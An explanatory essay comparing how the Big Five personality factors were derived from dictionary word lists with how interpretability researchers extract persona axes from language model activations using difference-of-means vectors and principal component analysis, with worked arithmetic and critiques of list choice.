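# How the choice of words decides the axes: the lexical hypothesis, factor analysis and the search for dimensions inside language models

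## Word lists, activations and principal components

The lexical hypothesis is the idea that the differences in personality people most need to talk about have become words in their language. Psychologists who worked from it collected adjectives that describe character, asked people to rate themselves or someone they knew on each one, and looked for groups of adjectives whose ratings rose and fell together. People who get high ratings for "hard-working" also tend to get high ratings for "prepared" and low ones for "messy", so these three words belong in one group. The statistical method for finding such groups is factor analysis. After several decades of work on the lists, its best-known result is the Big Five, the five dimensions behind most personality research today:

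- Openness to experience covers curiosity, imagination and interest in new ideas.
- Conscientiousness covers self-discipline, hard work and care over details.
- Extraversion covers sociability, energy and boldness.
- Agreeableness covers kindness and readiness to help or cooperate.
- Neuroticism covers how easily a person becomes anxious, irritable or low.

Each dimension is a continuous scale, so a person has a position on all five and does not belong to a type.

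Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, now do something similar with language models. For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues listed 275 roles with help from the language model Claude Sonnet 4. They prompted three other models to answer questions in each role, recorded the models' activations (the numbers computed inside them), and looked for the main directions in which the roles differed. The strongest direction ran from characters like the bard and the ghost to occupations like the reviewer and the consultant. Lu and colleagues interpret it as measuring how close a role is to the helpful assistant the models play by default.

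| | Personality psychology | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| The list | Trait adjectives | Roles, traits or emotions |
| The measurement | People rate themselves or others on each adjective | Researchers record a model's activations for each item |
| One point in the data | A person, with one number per adjective | A list item, with one number per activation coordinate |
| The analysis | Usually factor analysis | Usually principal component analysis |
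| The result | Factors, which a psychologist names | Components, which a researcher names |

When a psychologist adds an adjective to the list, every person in the data gets one more number, whereas an interpretability researcher who adds a role adds a data point without changing the set of coordinates. In both fields, researchers choose the list before they compute any axes.

### Activations and directions

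A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer it represents the token as a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, called an activation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe the activation as a point that moves through one large space as each layer updates it.

Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and three fix a point in a room. The same geometry works for an activation with thousands of numbers, although nobody can picture it. The activation is a point in this space, and a direction is an arrow from the origin. The projection of the activation onto the direction is how far along the arrow's line the point lies, measured from the origin to where a perpendicular from the point meets the line. If the arrow has length 1, the projection is the sum of the products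 of the matching numbers. For the activation (2, 5) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), it is 2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 5.2.

Some directions in activation space seem to correspond to things people have words for. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of furriness: if a layer's activation has a large projection onto the furriness direction, the model is representing the input as strongly furry at that layer. The general assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. In the version given by Karlekar, Shi and colleagues in *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), concepts that humans can interpret, such as sentiment or toxicity, correspond to linear directions in activation space. If so, a researcher can measure a concept by projecting activations onto its direction, and can try to change the model's behaviour by adding a vector in that direction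 to the activations, which is known as steering.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that "linear" covers several different claims. One is that moving from one concept to another always means adding roughly the same vector. Another is that a weighted sum of the activation's numbers is enough to read off a property. A third is that an activation is a sum of many feature directions, each with its own strength. Evidence for one of these claims isn't automatically evidence for the others. Some concepts also need more than a single vector. For example, models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, which need two dimensions.

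In practice, a direction often stops working when the context changes. Karlekar and colleagues study harmful requests as one example. Some requests in their data are direct and others use role-play or hypotheticals, and the direction that best separates harmful from harmless requests can differ between the two styles. They suggest that the direction may have captured something that only correlated with harm in the original prompts, or that the model may encode harm differently in different settings. Either way, a direction labelled "harm" partly reflects how harm appeared in a particular set of prompts. The same caution applies to every direction in a set of several hundred. Lu and colleagues themselves write that treating the assistant character as one linear direction is "likely flawed".

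### A concept vector as a difference of means

The usual way to get an arrow for a concept is very simple. Collect activations from text that shows the concept and from text that doesn't, average each set, and subtract:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

Suppose a model had only two numbers per activation. Two calm answers give (5, 1) and (7, 3), with an average of (6, 2). Two agitated answers give (1, 4) and (3, 6), with an average of (2, 5). The difference between the averages, (4, −3), is the concept vector for calmness. Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.8, −0.6). The projection onto this direction is 3.6 for the calm average and −1.4 for the agitated average. A new answer at (5, 2) has a projection of 2.8, so by this measure it is fairly calm.

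*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) used this calculation to find an altruism vector in the model Qwen 2.5-7B. A second model scored each answer for altruism from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only pairs in which the answer meant to be altruistic scored at least 50 and its counterpart scored below 50. They averaged the activations over each answer's tokens, subtracted within each pair, and averaged the differences.

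Subtraction removes whatever the two sets have in common, such as topic and grammar, and keeps all the differences, including unwanted ones. If the calm answers in the toy example were also shorter, the arrow would point partly towards shortness.

A trait has a natural opposite to subtract, but a role like the bard doesn't. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over the model's answers in that role, then subtracted the average of all the role vectors. The bard's vector therefore represents how the bard differs from the average role on the list, so the other roles partly affect it before any search for axes begins.

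### Covariance and principal components

Once each item has a vector, the next step is to find the directions in which the items differ most. An example with four roles, each given two invented numbers, shows how this works. The two columns of numbers average 5 and 4.

| Role | Activation | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | (8, 5) | (3, 1) |
| Reviewer | (6, 7) | (1, 3) |
| Bard | (4, 1) | (−1, −3) |
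| Ghost | (2, 3) | (−3, −1) |

The variance of a column is the average of its squared values after the subtraction. For the first number this is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5, and for the second it is also 5. The covariance is the average product of the two numbers, here (3 + 3 + 3 + 3) / 4 = 3. It is positive because roles with a high first number tend to have a high second number too. A covariance of zero would mean no linear relationship between them. The covariance matrix is a table of all these values, with variances on the diagonal and covariances elsewhere:

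$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Plotted, the four points form a cloud stretched along the upward diagonal. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds that diagonal. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, gives the procedure in three steps. First, PCA finds the direction along which the points have the greatest variance. Then it finds the direction of greatest variance among those at right angles to the first. It repeats this, always at right angles to every direction already chosen, until no dimensions are left.

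In the example, the first component is the direction (1, 1), scaled to length 1, and the variance along it is 8. The only direction at right angles to it is (1, −1), and the variance along that is 2. We can compute the components with matrix algebra instead of searching for them, because they are the directions that the covariance matrix $S$ stretches without turning. Multiplying $S$ by (1, 1) gives (8, 8), the same direction 8 times as long, and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (2, −2). Mathematicians call these directions eigenvectors and the stretching factors eigenvalues.

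The total variance is 5 + 5 = 10, and the components divide the same total into 8 + 2. The first component therefore "explains" 80% of the variance, meaning that sliding every point onto that component's line would keep 80% of the total variance and lose the other 20%. "Explains" is an unfortunate word, since the percentage doesn't measure causation. The percentage also applies only to one set of points. Lu and colleagues needed 4 components to reach 70% of the variance among the role vectors in Gemma 2 27B, 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. In the models' activations on 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the components from the role analysis accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance, depending on the model.

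Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, call the 70% mark a common but subjective cut-off. They also give an example of how a component gets its name. Nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth produced a first component with 78.8% of the variance and a second with 16.7%. Each measurement has a loading, a number that shows how strongly it is related to a component. All nine loadings on the first component had the same sign, so they read it as overall size. On the second, the three length measurements had one sign and the six height and width measurements had the other, so they read it as an aspect of shape. Which end counts as positive is arbitrary and can change with the software. For role vectors, researchers instead look at which roles lie towards each end and choose a label that fits. They name a PCA component after computing it, whereas they choose the name for a difference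 of means beforehand.

PCA depends on the assumption that the directions with the most variance are the ones worth knowing about. Shlens illustrates this with a ball on a spring, filmed by three badly placed cameras. Each camera gives two coordinates, so every moment yields six numbers, even though the ball only moves back and forth along one line. PCA can recover that line because the ball's motion produces much more variance than the noise does. When nobody knows beforehand what produced the variance, as with roles in a language model, PCA can't show whether the largest component is also the most important.

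The result of PCA also depends on the units. Doubling every first number in the four-role example raises that column's variance from 5 to 20, turns the leading component towards the first coordinate, and raises that component's share of the total variance from 80% to about 88%. Jolliffe and Cadima note that analysts often avoid this by first rescaling every variable to the same spread, which is equivalent to using correlations instead of covariances. A difference of means is less sensitive to such choices because, as Yao and colleagues point out, it doesn't require a definition of length or angle, which PCA needs to rank directions by variance.

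Factor analysis, the psychologists' method, starts from a model of why variables correlate. It posits a few unobserved variables, the factors, and treats each rating as a weighted sum of them plus an error specific to that adjective. With one factor this is $x_i = \lambda_i f + e_i$, where $x_i$ is a person's rating on adjective $i$, $f$ is the person's position on the factor, $\lambda_i$ is the adjective's loading and $e_i$ is the error. If the ratings and the factor are scaled to have a variance of 1, and the errors are uncorrelated with the factor and with each other, the correlation between two adjectives is the product of their loadings. If "hard-working" loads 0.8 on conscientiousness and "prepared" loads 0.7, they should correlate at 0.56. If "messy" loads −0.6, it should correlate with "hard-working" at −0.48. The analyst works backwards from the observed correlations to loadings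 that would produce them. PCA has no separate error term and redescribes all of the variance, whether or not the variables share it. In practice the two methods often give similar axes, and with either one the researcher has to decide how many axes to keep and whether to rotate them.

Both methods can find only the variation present in their data. Jolliffe and Cadima stress that principal components are defined by the dataset, not in advance. Lu and colleagues say that their set of characters is "likely incomplete" and suspect that it misses some dimensions of persona, though they take the small number of components needed as a sign that they captured important parts of the space. Anthropic, the AI company where several of the researchers work, makes a broader claim in its own account of the study: that finding the same leading axis in three different models suggests something general about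 how language models organise characters. That may be right, but all three models were given the same 275 roles, so the agreement could come from the models or from the list. Personality psychologists face the same difficulty when two groups of people fill in the same questionnaire and their answers yield the same factors.

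## The lexical hypothesis and how the Big Five was derived

As John (2008) points out, psychologists didn't deduce the Big Five from a theory of personality. They relied instead on the lexical hypothesis, which has two postulates:

1. When a difference between people matters to the speakers of a language, they come to have words for it.
2. The more important the difference, the more likely they are to have a single word for it.

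In *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits*, Goldberg (1993) traces the idea to Francis Galton, who in 1884 used a dictionary to estimate that at least a thousand English words describe character.

Saucier and Goldberg (1996), in *The Language of Personality*, give the second postulate two forms. One is that many languages should have a term for an important difference, and the other is that a single language should have many synonyms and near-synonyms for it. The two forms needn't agree, since English could have dozens of words for a quality that few other languages have a term for.

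Neither postulate implies that the dictionary is complete, but Raymond Cattell, whose shortened word list later yielded the five factors, came close to claiming that it was. In *The Description of Personality* (1943), he assumed that language already covers "all aspects of human personality which are or have been of importance". He made an exception for behaviour that doesn't affect other people. If chairs, cars and cheeses could talk, he wrote, we would have words for light and heavy sitters, different kinds of gear changer and the habits of digestive organs.

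A factor found among the words doesn't necessarily cause anything. Saucier and Goldberg borrow biology's distinction between the phenotype (what an observer can see) and the genotype (what lies underneath and produces it), and they treat personality words as describing only the phenotype. Calling someone anxious describes how they come across but doesn't explain why. Saucier and Goldberg also don't assume that the quality lasts, which is one reason they prefer the word "attribute" to "trait".

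### From 17,953 words to 35 variables

Choosing the words took decades. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert published a list of 17,953 terms that can describe people or their behaviour, which they took from Webster's unabridged dictionary and sorted into four groups.

| Group | Terms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stable traits | 4,504 | aggressive, introverted, sociable |
| Temporary states | 4,541 | frantic, rejoicing |
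| Social evaluations | 5,226 | worthy, insignificant |
| Everything else, including physique and talent | 3,682 | lean, gifted |

Allport and Odbert thought only the first group named real and lasting tendencies. Keeping only that group removes three-quarters of the words, and its boundaries were unclear. When other judges sorted the words, their agreement averaged only about 47%, and Allport and Odbert published Odbert's own version.

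A list of 4,504 adjectives was too long to use for rating people, so Cattell set out to shorten it. A psychologist and a student of literature separately grouped words that an educated person would treat as interchangeable. They added a few hundred words from outside the trait group, mostly states such as "grateful" and "rebellious" that can also be lasting attitudes. They removed hundreds of others as too vague, figurative or rare, among them "macaronic", "puffy" and "staccato". After two or three months their categories were converging. Some categories shaded into one another, and Cattell admits that the two had to separate these by "arbitrary incisions". They settled their disagreements in a meeting with other psychologists.

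The result was about 160 categories, most of them pairs of opposites such as talkative and taciturn. Pairing took judgement too. Cattell asked whether the opposite of "creative" was "sterile" or "destructive", and when in doubt he left words unpaired, as separate variables. He then added the types and syndromes that psychologists had described over the previous century or so, starting with the classical temperaments, and was astonished that the dictionary categories already covered nearly all of them. This is probably his best evidence for the first postulate, although psychologists who write in ordinary language will tend to describe types that it can express. Some categories for interests and abilities brought the list to 171.

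This was the first step that involved rating people. Cattell found 100 adults, including a lumberjack and a Nova Scotian fisherman, and asked one close acquaintance of each to judge whether that person was above or below average on each of the 171 variables. He then correlated every variable with every other, which gave 14,535 coefficients. He looked for clusters in which each variable correlated with all the others at 0.45 or more, and listed 60, plus seven smaller ones.

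For the last cut, Cattell compared his 67 clusters with those in a dozen published rating studies and kept the 35 that other investigators had also found (Johnson, 2023, *Five Strong and Recurrent Personality Factors*). This rule favours whatever psychologists were already looking for, and Cattell knew the danger. He had noticed that all but two of the researchers who reported a factor of will or character were English, while every study that found a dominance factor was American. He compared the factor analyst to a miller, who can grind only the grist he has been given, and thought that researchers with the same interests might choose similar traits and so find similar factors.

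The arithmetic was also unreliable. According to *Big-Five Model* (2023), the correlations had to be calculated on mechanical adding machines, and nobody knows how many mistakes they contain. Goldberg reports that the psychologist John Digman found clerical errors in the correlation tables of two of Cattell's studies while preparing data for a class in 1978.

### Eight groups of people, one set of variables

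Cattell's factor analyses of the 35 variables gave 11 factors in one study and 12 in another. In 1949 Donald Fiske used 22 of the variables and found five factors in self-ratings, peer ratings and psychologists' ratings. He had also simplified the wording. One of Cattell's scales ran from "sophisticated, intelligent, assertive" to "simple, stupid, submissive", and Fiske kept only "assertive" and "submissive".

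Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal, who worked at a US Air Force personnel laboratory, wanted to explain the discrepancy. For *Recurrent Personality Factors Based on Trait Ratings*, Tupes and Christal (1961) analysed eight sets of ratings, all on Cattell's variables or close copies of them:

- One set covered 790 male graduates of officer candidate school. They had lived, eaten and trained in groups of 25 to 30, and each man rated everyone else in his group after somewhere between three weeks and a year together.
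- Two sets came from the same 125 officer candidates. They rated each other in groups of 12 after a three-day assessment, and again in new groups near the end of a six-month course.
- About 500 majors and lieutenant colonels rated each other while they were students at the Air Force's staff school.
- Two sets were Cattell's own, one for male and one for female university students.
- The last two were Fiske's. Teammates rated a class of first-year graduate students in clinical psychology, and so, separately, did experienced psychologists and psychiatrists.

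In the largest group of officer candidates, each man had to pick the third of his comrades who best fitted "silent" and the third who best fitted "talkative", then do the same for every other pair of traits, so he couldn't rate all his friends as good-natured. Tupes and Christal put the reliability of a single rater at about 0.2 to 0.3, but summing the judgements of 10 to 20 raters gave much more reliable scores.

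They found five recurrent factors. People high on Surgency, now usually called extraversion, were talkative, frank, adventurous, assertive and energetic. Those high on Agreeableness were good-natured, cooperative and trustful, and those high on Dependability were responsible and conscientious. Emotional Stability separated placid, poised people from those who were worried and easily upset. The fifth factor, Culture, was weaker. Only three variables (cultured, polished and independent-minded) marked it in all eight sets, and it split into two factors among Cattell's female students, who were the only women in the data. Johnson sees this split as a reason to ask whether men and women have the same factor structure.

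Tupes and Christal suspected that Cattell and Fiske had found different numbers of factors because they rotated them differently, so they used a single method throughout. They acknowledged that they knew which variable was which, didn't treat the eight analyses as independent, and aimed to rotate the results towards a similar structure. Some of the agreement between the groups therefore resulted from their choices. As a check, they had an IBM 650 computer rotate the factors for one group by a fixed rule, and they found the same five factors again.

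Tupes and Christal chose data sets that differed as much as possible in the people being rated, the raters and the situation, and as little as possible in the traits. Their study is therefore good evidence that the five factors don't depend on who is rating whom, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they depend on the list of traits. Lu and colleagues' comparison of three language models has a similar limitation, because it used one list of roles throughout.

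The fifth factor shows how the choice of variables can affect what a factor appears to measure. According to Goldberg, Cattell first wrote variables for intellect, replaced them with an intelligence test in 1947, and left out the test too in later studies. With hardly any intellect variables in their data, Tupes and Christal found a factor marked by words like "cultured" and named it Culture. When Goldberg and others put the intellect words back, the factor looked like intellect. He calls the earlier name a historical accident.

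The Air Force report was obscure and might have had no influence if Warren Norman, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, hadn't come across it. In a 1963 peer-rating study, Norman used 20 scales, the four he thought best represented each of the five factors, and found the same five factors again. This showed that they weren't a fluke of the earlier samples. But he had chosen every scale to represent one of the five, so the study had no scales that could reveal a sixth.

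### Back to the dictionary

Norman thought that Cattell's variables suffered from the limited computing of the 1930s and 1940s, and that a fair sample of the English vocabulary would reveal dimensions beyond the five. He started again from a newer edition of the dictionary. Saucier and Goldberg (2001) report in *Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors* that Norman's team extracted 18,125 terms and dropped pure evaluations and physical and medical words. They divided the rest into stable traits, temporary states and activities, and social roles, relationships and effects. In 1967 this left about 2,800 words for stable traits.

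Lewis Goldberg cut these to 1,710 by removing the words people use least and those that least describe a disposition. That was still a lot of words for one person to rate. According to *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (Cutler and Condon, 2022), Goldberg gave the full set to 187 American students and Norman gave it to 123 in Australia. Goldberg then used the same two rules to make shorter sets of 540, 566 and 587 terms, which university students used to describe themselves and people they knew. He rescaled each student's ratings to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that someone who gave everything a high number would not distort the correlations. In work published in 1990, he grouped related adjectives into clusters before the factor analysis and again found five factors. In 1996 Saucier and Goldberg reduced the list to the 435 most familiar adjectives and found a similar result in more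 than 500 self-descriptions and nearly 400 descriptions of other people.

This is much better evidence than Norman's 20 scales. The words came from a fresh search of the dictionary, and nobody had picked them to fit five factors. Goldberg didn't want to find five either, since he preferred his colleague Dean Peabody's three-factor model and thought the five-factor structure an "aesthetic nightmare". He analysed one set of ratings after another for about ten years, and each time he found the five factors, though never in exactly the same form. He concluded that Norman was wrong to guess that a bigger list would reveal more dimensions.

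The number of factors was steadier than the exact position of the axes. Goldberg estimates that samples need around 1,000 people to keep the axes from shifting noticeably between them. Changing the words also shifts the axes, and adding more raters can't correct for that. Peabody and Goldberg (1989) treat the selection of variables as by far the most important influence on any factor structure. Goldberg compares this to early map-making, when any set of axes would have described the globe equally well and cartographers had to agree on one. In 1992 he published standard sets of adjectives, called markers, to help psychologists agree on positions for the five factors.

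The five factors still aren't entirely settled. Paul Costa and Robert McCrae had built a questionnaire around three factors, neuroticism, extraversion and openness. They added agreeableness and conscientiousness in the 1980s, after Goldberg had shown them his results. Their version puts warmth under extraversion, while the dictionary-based version puts it under agreeableness. Their version also has openness to experience as a factor, where the dictionary-based version has intellect or imagination.

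The derivation therefore began from the dictionary twice, with a separate series of cuts each time.

| Year | Terms left | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1936 | 4,504 of 17,953 | Keep stable traits |
| 1943 | About 160 | Merge synonyms and pair opposites |
| 1943 | 171 | Add interests and abilities |
| 1943 | 60, plus 7 small clusters | Group variables whose ratings correlate |
| 1945 | 35 | Keep clusters that other researchers had found |
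| 1963 | 20 | Take four scales for each of five factors |
| 1967 | About 2,800 of 18,125 | Start again and keep stable traits |
| 1982 | 1,710 | Drop rare words and weak dispositions |
| 1990 | 540 to 587 | Apply the same two rules more strictly |
| 1996 | 435 | Keep the most familiar adjectives |

### What the researchers left out

Both series of cuts excluded much the same kinds of word. They removed words for states such as "embarrassed", although some people are embarrassed so often that the word describes a lasting trait. They also removed evaluations such as "excellent", physical terms such as "tall", social roles such as "professional" and social effects such as "popular". Saucier and Goldberg concede in their 1996 chapter that most of these categories have no clear boundary with personality, and they call for studies of how different exclusion rules change the results.

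The rules for excluding words can stop a factor from appearing, so when the words for a quality have been excluded, the lack of a matching factor is no evidence about people. The 435-adjective study had too few strongly evaluative words, and too few about attractiveness, for either kind to form its own factor. Researchers who included more of these words have found other structures. Each exclusion can still be reasonably defended, since few psychologists would count height as personality.

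Researchers also leave out rare words such as "gnathonic" and "theromorphic", because hardly anyone could rate a friend on them. They assume that common words cover what the rare ones mean. Saucier and Goldberg point out that this assumption could be tested by printing a definition next to each word. The focus on adjectives also excludes nouns and verbs, as in "She's a maverick" or "He never gossips", and some languages have few adjectives or none.

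Merging synonyms is awkward for the lexical hypothesis because it discards the dictionary's evidence about how important each quality is. When Cattell's two judges had finished, the category around "talkative" contained 48 words, "frank" had 24 and "clever" had six. Cattell had used the dictionary to decide which qualities to include, but he ignored these differences and gave each category one variable. Yet according to the second postulate, in the form that applies within a single language, 48 words are a sign that talkativeness matters a great deal. If he had kept every synonym, however, talkativeness would have had eight times as many variables as cleverness, and the correlations among those 48 near-copies would have pulled a factor towards them. He had to choose one weighting or the other, and he couldn't tell from the ratings which was right.

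Cutler and Condon note that one or two people usually decided which words to cut, relying on their own sense of which were synonymous, ambiguous or irrelevant. They cite evidence that such decisions can meaningfully alter the resulting structure.

### The premises and the objections to them

Psychologists who derive the main dimensions of personality from the dictionary must assume that ordinary speakers have noticed and named the differences that matter. Jack Block, a personality psychologist with his own two-factor model, attacked this assumption in 1995. He argued that ordinary speakers are novices at describing personality, and that a science shouldn't take its list of traits from them.

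Saucier and Goldberg reply that scientific concepts often grow out of everyday ones. Height, weight and age are folk concepts that a science of physical differences still needs, along with others. They also think that personality is a special case because people talk to each other, and much of what we call personality is behaviour that other people respond to. If atoms or bodily organs talked to each other, scientists would want to study what they said too.

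The reply justifies starting from ordinary words but not stopping there, and Saucier and Goldberg accept this, calling folk concepts basic but not exhaustive. Everyday vocabulary also reflects its history. Allport and Odbert had pointed out that "sincere" and "pious" came out of the Protestant Reformation and "selfish" from the Presbyterians. Cattell answered that selfishness surely existed before the Presbyterians, and that people had a word for it. He also thought English speakers cover the meaning of a word like "Schadenfreude" with parts of "spiteful", "smug" and "malevolent". Even if he is right, researchers who start from languages that divide the same meanings differently will have different variables to correlate.

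The next assumption is that the number of words for a quality reflects its importance. Critics object that people may talk a lot about something for other reasons, such as gossip, politeness or fun. Cattell himself noted that English speakers keep coining slang for being drunk and for being broke. Saucier and Goldberg answer with a "moderate realism", in which one isolated adjective means very little but a large cluster of related, frequently used words very probably refers to something real. This addresses the worry that a named quality might be imaginary, but it doesn't show that the quality with the most words matters most. Drunkenness, for example, is real and has many words, but that doesn't necessarily make it important. Comparing many languages is a better test, because a local taste for slang should affect the result less.

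Block argued that many important features of personality are too complex for a single word. "Brave" doesn't tell us that a man is brave with strangers but timid with his family, and "generous" doesn't tell us whether a woman gives to charity out of sympathy or to impress her neighbours. Cattell ran into this problem while making his list, which has separate entries for "kind (by disposition)" and "kind (on principle)". He needed the brackets because English has no pair of adjectives for the difference.

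Saucier and Goldberg respond that a rater treats a single word as a short sentence, so that "courageous" means "I am typically courageous". They add that large collections of questionnaire scales, which use longer phrases, give much the same factors as single words. In their 2005 defence of the lexical approach, Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee argue that many adjectives together can define a dimension that none of them names exactly. These are good replies if the aim is to find a few broad dimensions, but they are weaker against Block's point about context, because "typically" averages over the situations he wanted to keep apart.

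The approach also assumes that the shortened list still represents the full vocabulary. Saucier and Goldberg make a strong argument that this can be checked. A language has a limited number of words for personality, so a researcher can compare the sample with the whole, whereas nobody can tell whether a questionnaire is a fair sample of the endless items that could be written. They go too far when they say that the approach leaves the choice of variables to dictionaries or groups of raters instead of the investigator. The dictionary supplied 17,953 terms, but investigators decided which 4,504 of them were traits. They do leave a written record of each decision, so somebody else can reverse it and see whether the factors change.

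Finally, the factors have to describe people. Whether the ratings partly reflect the meanings of the words is a separate dispute, but even accurate ratings describe only what observers can see. Saucier and Goldberg, who defend the lexical approach, concede to its critics that the language of personality offers a framework for description and not necessarily for explanation, and that the same visible pattern can have different causes. Two people might get the same high rating for "anxious", one because of an inherited temperament and the other because of a dangerous job, and nobody could tell from the adjective which was which.

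## How axes are extracted from a language model with a list of concepts

To compute a vector for every item on a list, interpretability researchers first need text that shows each concept. The full procedure has eight steps:

1. Write the list of concepts.
2. Elicit each concept, by prompting the model to show it or by giving the model text that depicts it.
3. Discard text that fails to show the concept.
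4. Record the activations at one layer and average them.
5. Subtract a mean, either that of an opposite concept or that of the whole list.
6. Remove directions that seem to have nothing to do with the concepts (many studies skip this).
7. Run PCA on the resulting vectors.
8. Name the leading components after the items at their two ends.

Researchers have to make choices at nearly every step, and others could reasonably choose differently. Some of these choices add or remove items, so the vectors that go into the PCA often don't exactly match the list the researchers wrote.

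### Opposite instructions for one trait

Much of this work builds on a method that Chen, Arditi and colleagues published in *Persona Vectors* (2025). According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chen's team prompted a model to exhibit a trait, prompted it again to suppress the trait, and compared the activations. The team mainly studied evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up), and added optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour in further analyses.

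The method needs little material. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which adapts it, uses five pairs of opposite instructions for each trait, 20 questions for extracting the vector and another 20 for testing it. Another language model can write the instructions. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote the five pairs and a small Llama model answered the questions under each instruction, which produced 400 responses. The researchers then filtered the answers by score and subtracted the averages, as in the earlier altruism example.

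Averaging also requires choosing which tokens to use. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes three versions of every vector, one from all the tokens of the prompt, one from the prompt's last token, and one from all the tokens of the answer. The reported experiments use the answer version, the only one that covers text in which the model shows the trait.

The instructions also define the trait. One of the "evil" instructions in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* describes a quiet, calculating man named Alex who enjoys causing pain, and the opposite instruction describes an Alex with strong ethics who wants to promote human wellbeing. A vector from this pair mostly represents calculated cruelty. Instructions about greed, or about indifference to suffering, would probably have produced a somewhat different vector with the same label. When hundreds of people rate their friends on "cruel",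 the analysis averages over their different understandings of the word. The extraction method averages over five pairs of instructions, often written by a single author.

The method also requires the model to produce examples of each trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to extract 53 traits from two models with downloadable weights. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, refused to produce positive examples whenever the word "evil" appeared in its instructions, so there was no positive average from which to calculate a vector. They could get a vector for evil only by taking it from a fine-tuned variant of the model. Because safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, a study that drops the traits it can't elicit will tend to lose the most harmful ones.

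The seven vectors also don't represent seven separate dimensions. Beckmann and Butlin, citing Chen and colleagues' results, point out that the vectors aren't cleanly independent, because they shift together when developers fine-tune a model. Finding the number of separate directions requires extracting many vectors and analysing them together.

### 275 roles

Lu and colleagues did this with their list of roles. Claude Sonnet 4, which had helped to draft the list, also wrote five instructions for each role. Every role received the same 240 questions, so a difference between the bard and the analyst can't come from the questions. The researchers intended the questions to bring out differences in character. For example, one question is what the model thinks of people who take credit for others' work, which an acerbic character and a diplomatic one should answer differently. Combining the five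 instructions with the 240 questions gave 1,200 responses per role, or 330,000 for each of the three models.

GPT-4.1-mini judged how fully each response took on the role. It labeled a response "fully role-playing" if the model being studied didn't mention being an AI, and "somewhat role-playing" if that model still identified as an AI but showed some attributes of the role. Lu and colleagues averaged the two kinds separately for each role and kept only averages of at least ten responses, so a single role could produce two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". The PCA therefore ran on 448 vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama, all from the same 275 roles.

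This decision may have contributed to the main result. Many roles entered the analysis twice, once in character and once as an AI playing the character. That difference alone would spread the points along a line from role-playing to assistant, which is how Lu and colleagues interpret the first component.

The activations came from the middle layer of each model. The table gives three of the five most extreme roles at each end of the first three components, with the labels that Lu and colleagues chose. (An egregore is a kind of group spirit in occult writing.)

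| Component | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | **Role-playing to assistant-like:** bohemian, trickster, bard / engineer, analyst, researcher | **Role-playing to assistant-like:** bohemian, wanderer, trickster / evaluator, examiner, reviewer | **Role-playing to assistant-like:** ghost, hermit, wraith / interpreter, tutor, evaluator |
| Second | **Informal to systematic:** chef, bartender, playwright / synthesizer, theorist, perfectionist | **Collective to individual:** swarm, hive, egregore / procrastinator, amateur, teenager | **Collective to individual:** avatar, egregore, swarm / teenager, amateur, fool |
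| Third | **Solitary to relational?** archaeologist, collector, composer / teacher, tutor, instructor | **Empathetic to blunt?** caregiver, counselor, empath / hacker, spy, saboteur | **Passionate to robotic?** idealist, survivor, blogger / robot, mathematician, virus |

The question marks are Lu and colleagues' own.

Each model has its own activation coordinates, so these components can't be compared directly between models. Lu and colleagues instead measured how similar each component was to every role, and correlated those similarities between models. For the first component, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. For the second, it was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama, but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of the others. For the third, it was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's third component was almost unrelated to theirs.

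The names are less secure than the correlations, because a small shift in a component can greatly change the few roles at its ends. Lu and colleagues also passed the responses through the base version of Gemma, which has had no training as an assistant, and compared its components with the assistant version's by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two arrows in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The first three components had similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. Yet for the third, the two versions' lists of five roles share only the philosopher at one end, and only the tutor and the instructor at the other. One version's list includes an archaeologist, a collector and a composer, which suggests solitary work. The other's includes a simulacrum, a virus and an avatar, and a researcher who saw only that list would probably have chosen another name. Lu and colleagues also seem to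 have mixed up the two versions. The Gemma roles in the paper's main results, which the table above repeats, are identical to those its appendix gives for the base model, so the published names for Gemma's components may describe the wrong version.

Lu and colleagues take the similarity between the two versions as a sign that the axes probably exist before assistant training. It is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the base model was processing answers that the assistant version had written.

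The first component's name has better support, because the default assistant falls near one end of that component but not near either end of the next nine. Lu and colleagues collected another 1,200 responses to the same questions without assigning the model a role, using either no system prompt or one that told the model to behave normally. They then located the average of these responses on each of the first ten components, on a scale where the two most extreme roles were at 0 and 1. The average was 0.03 from the nearer end of the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the other nine.

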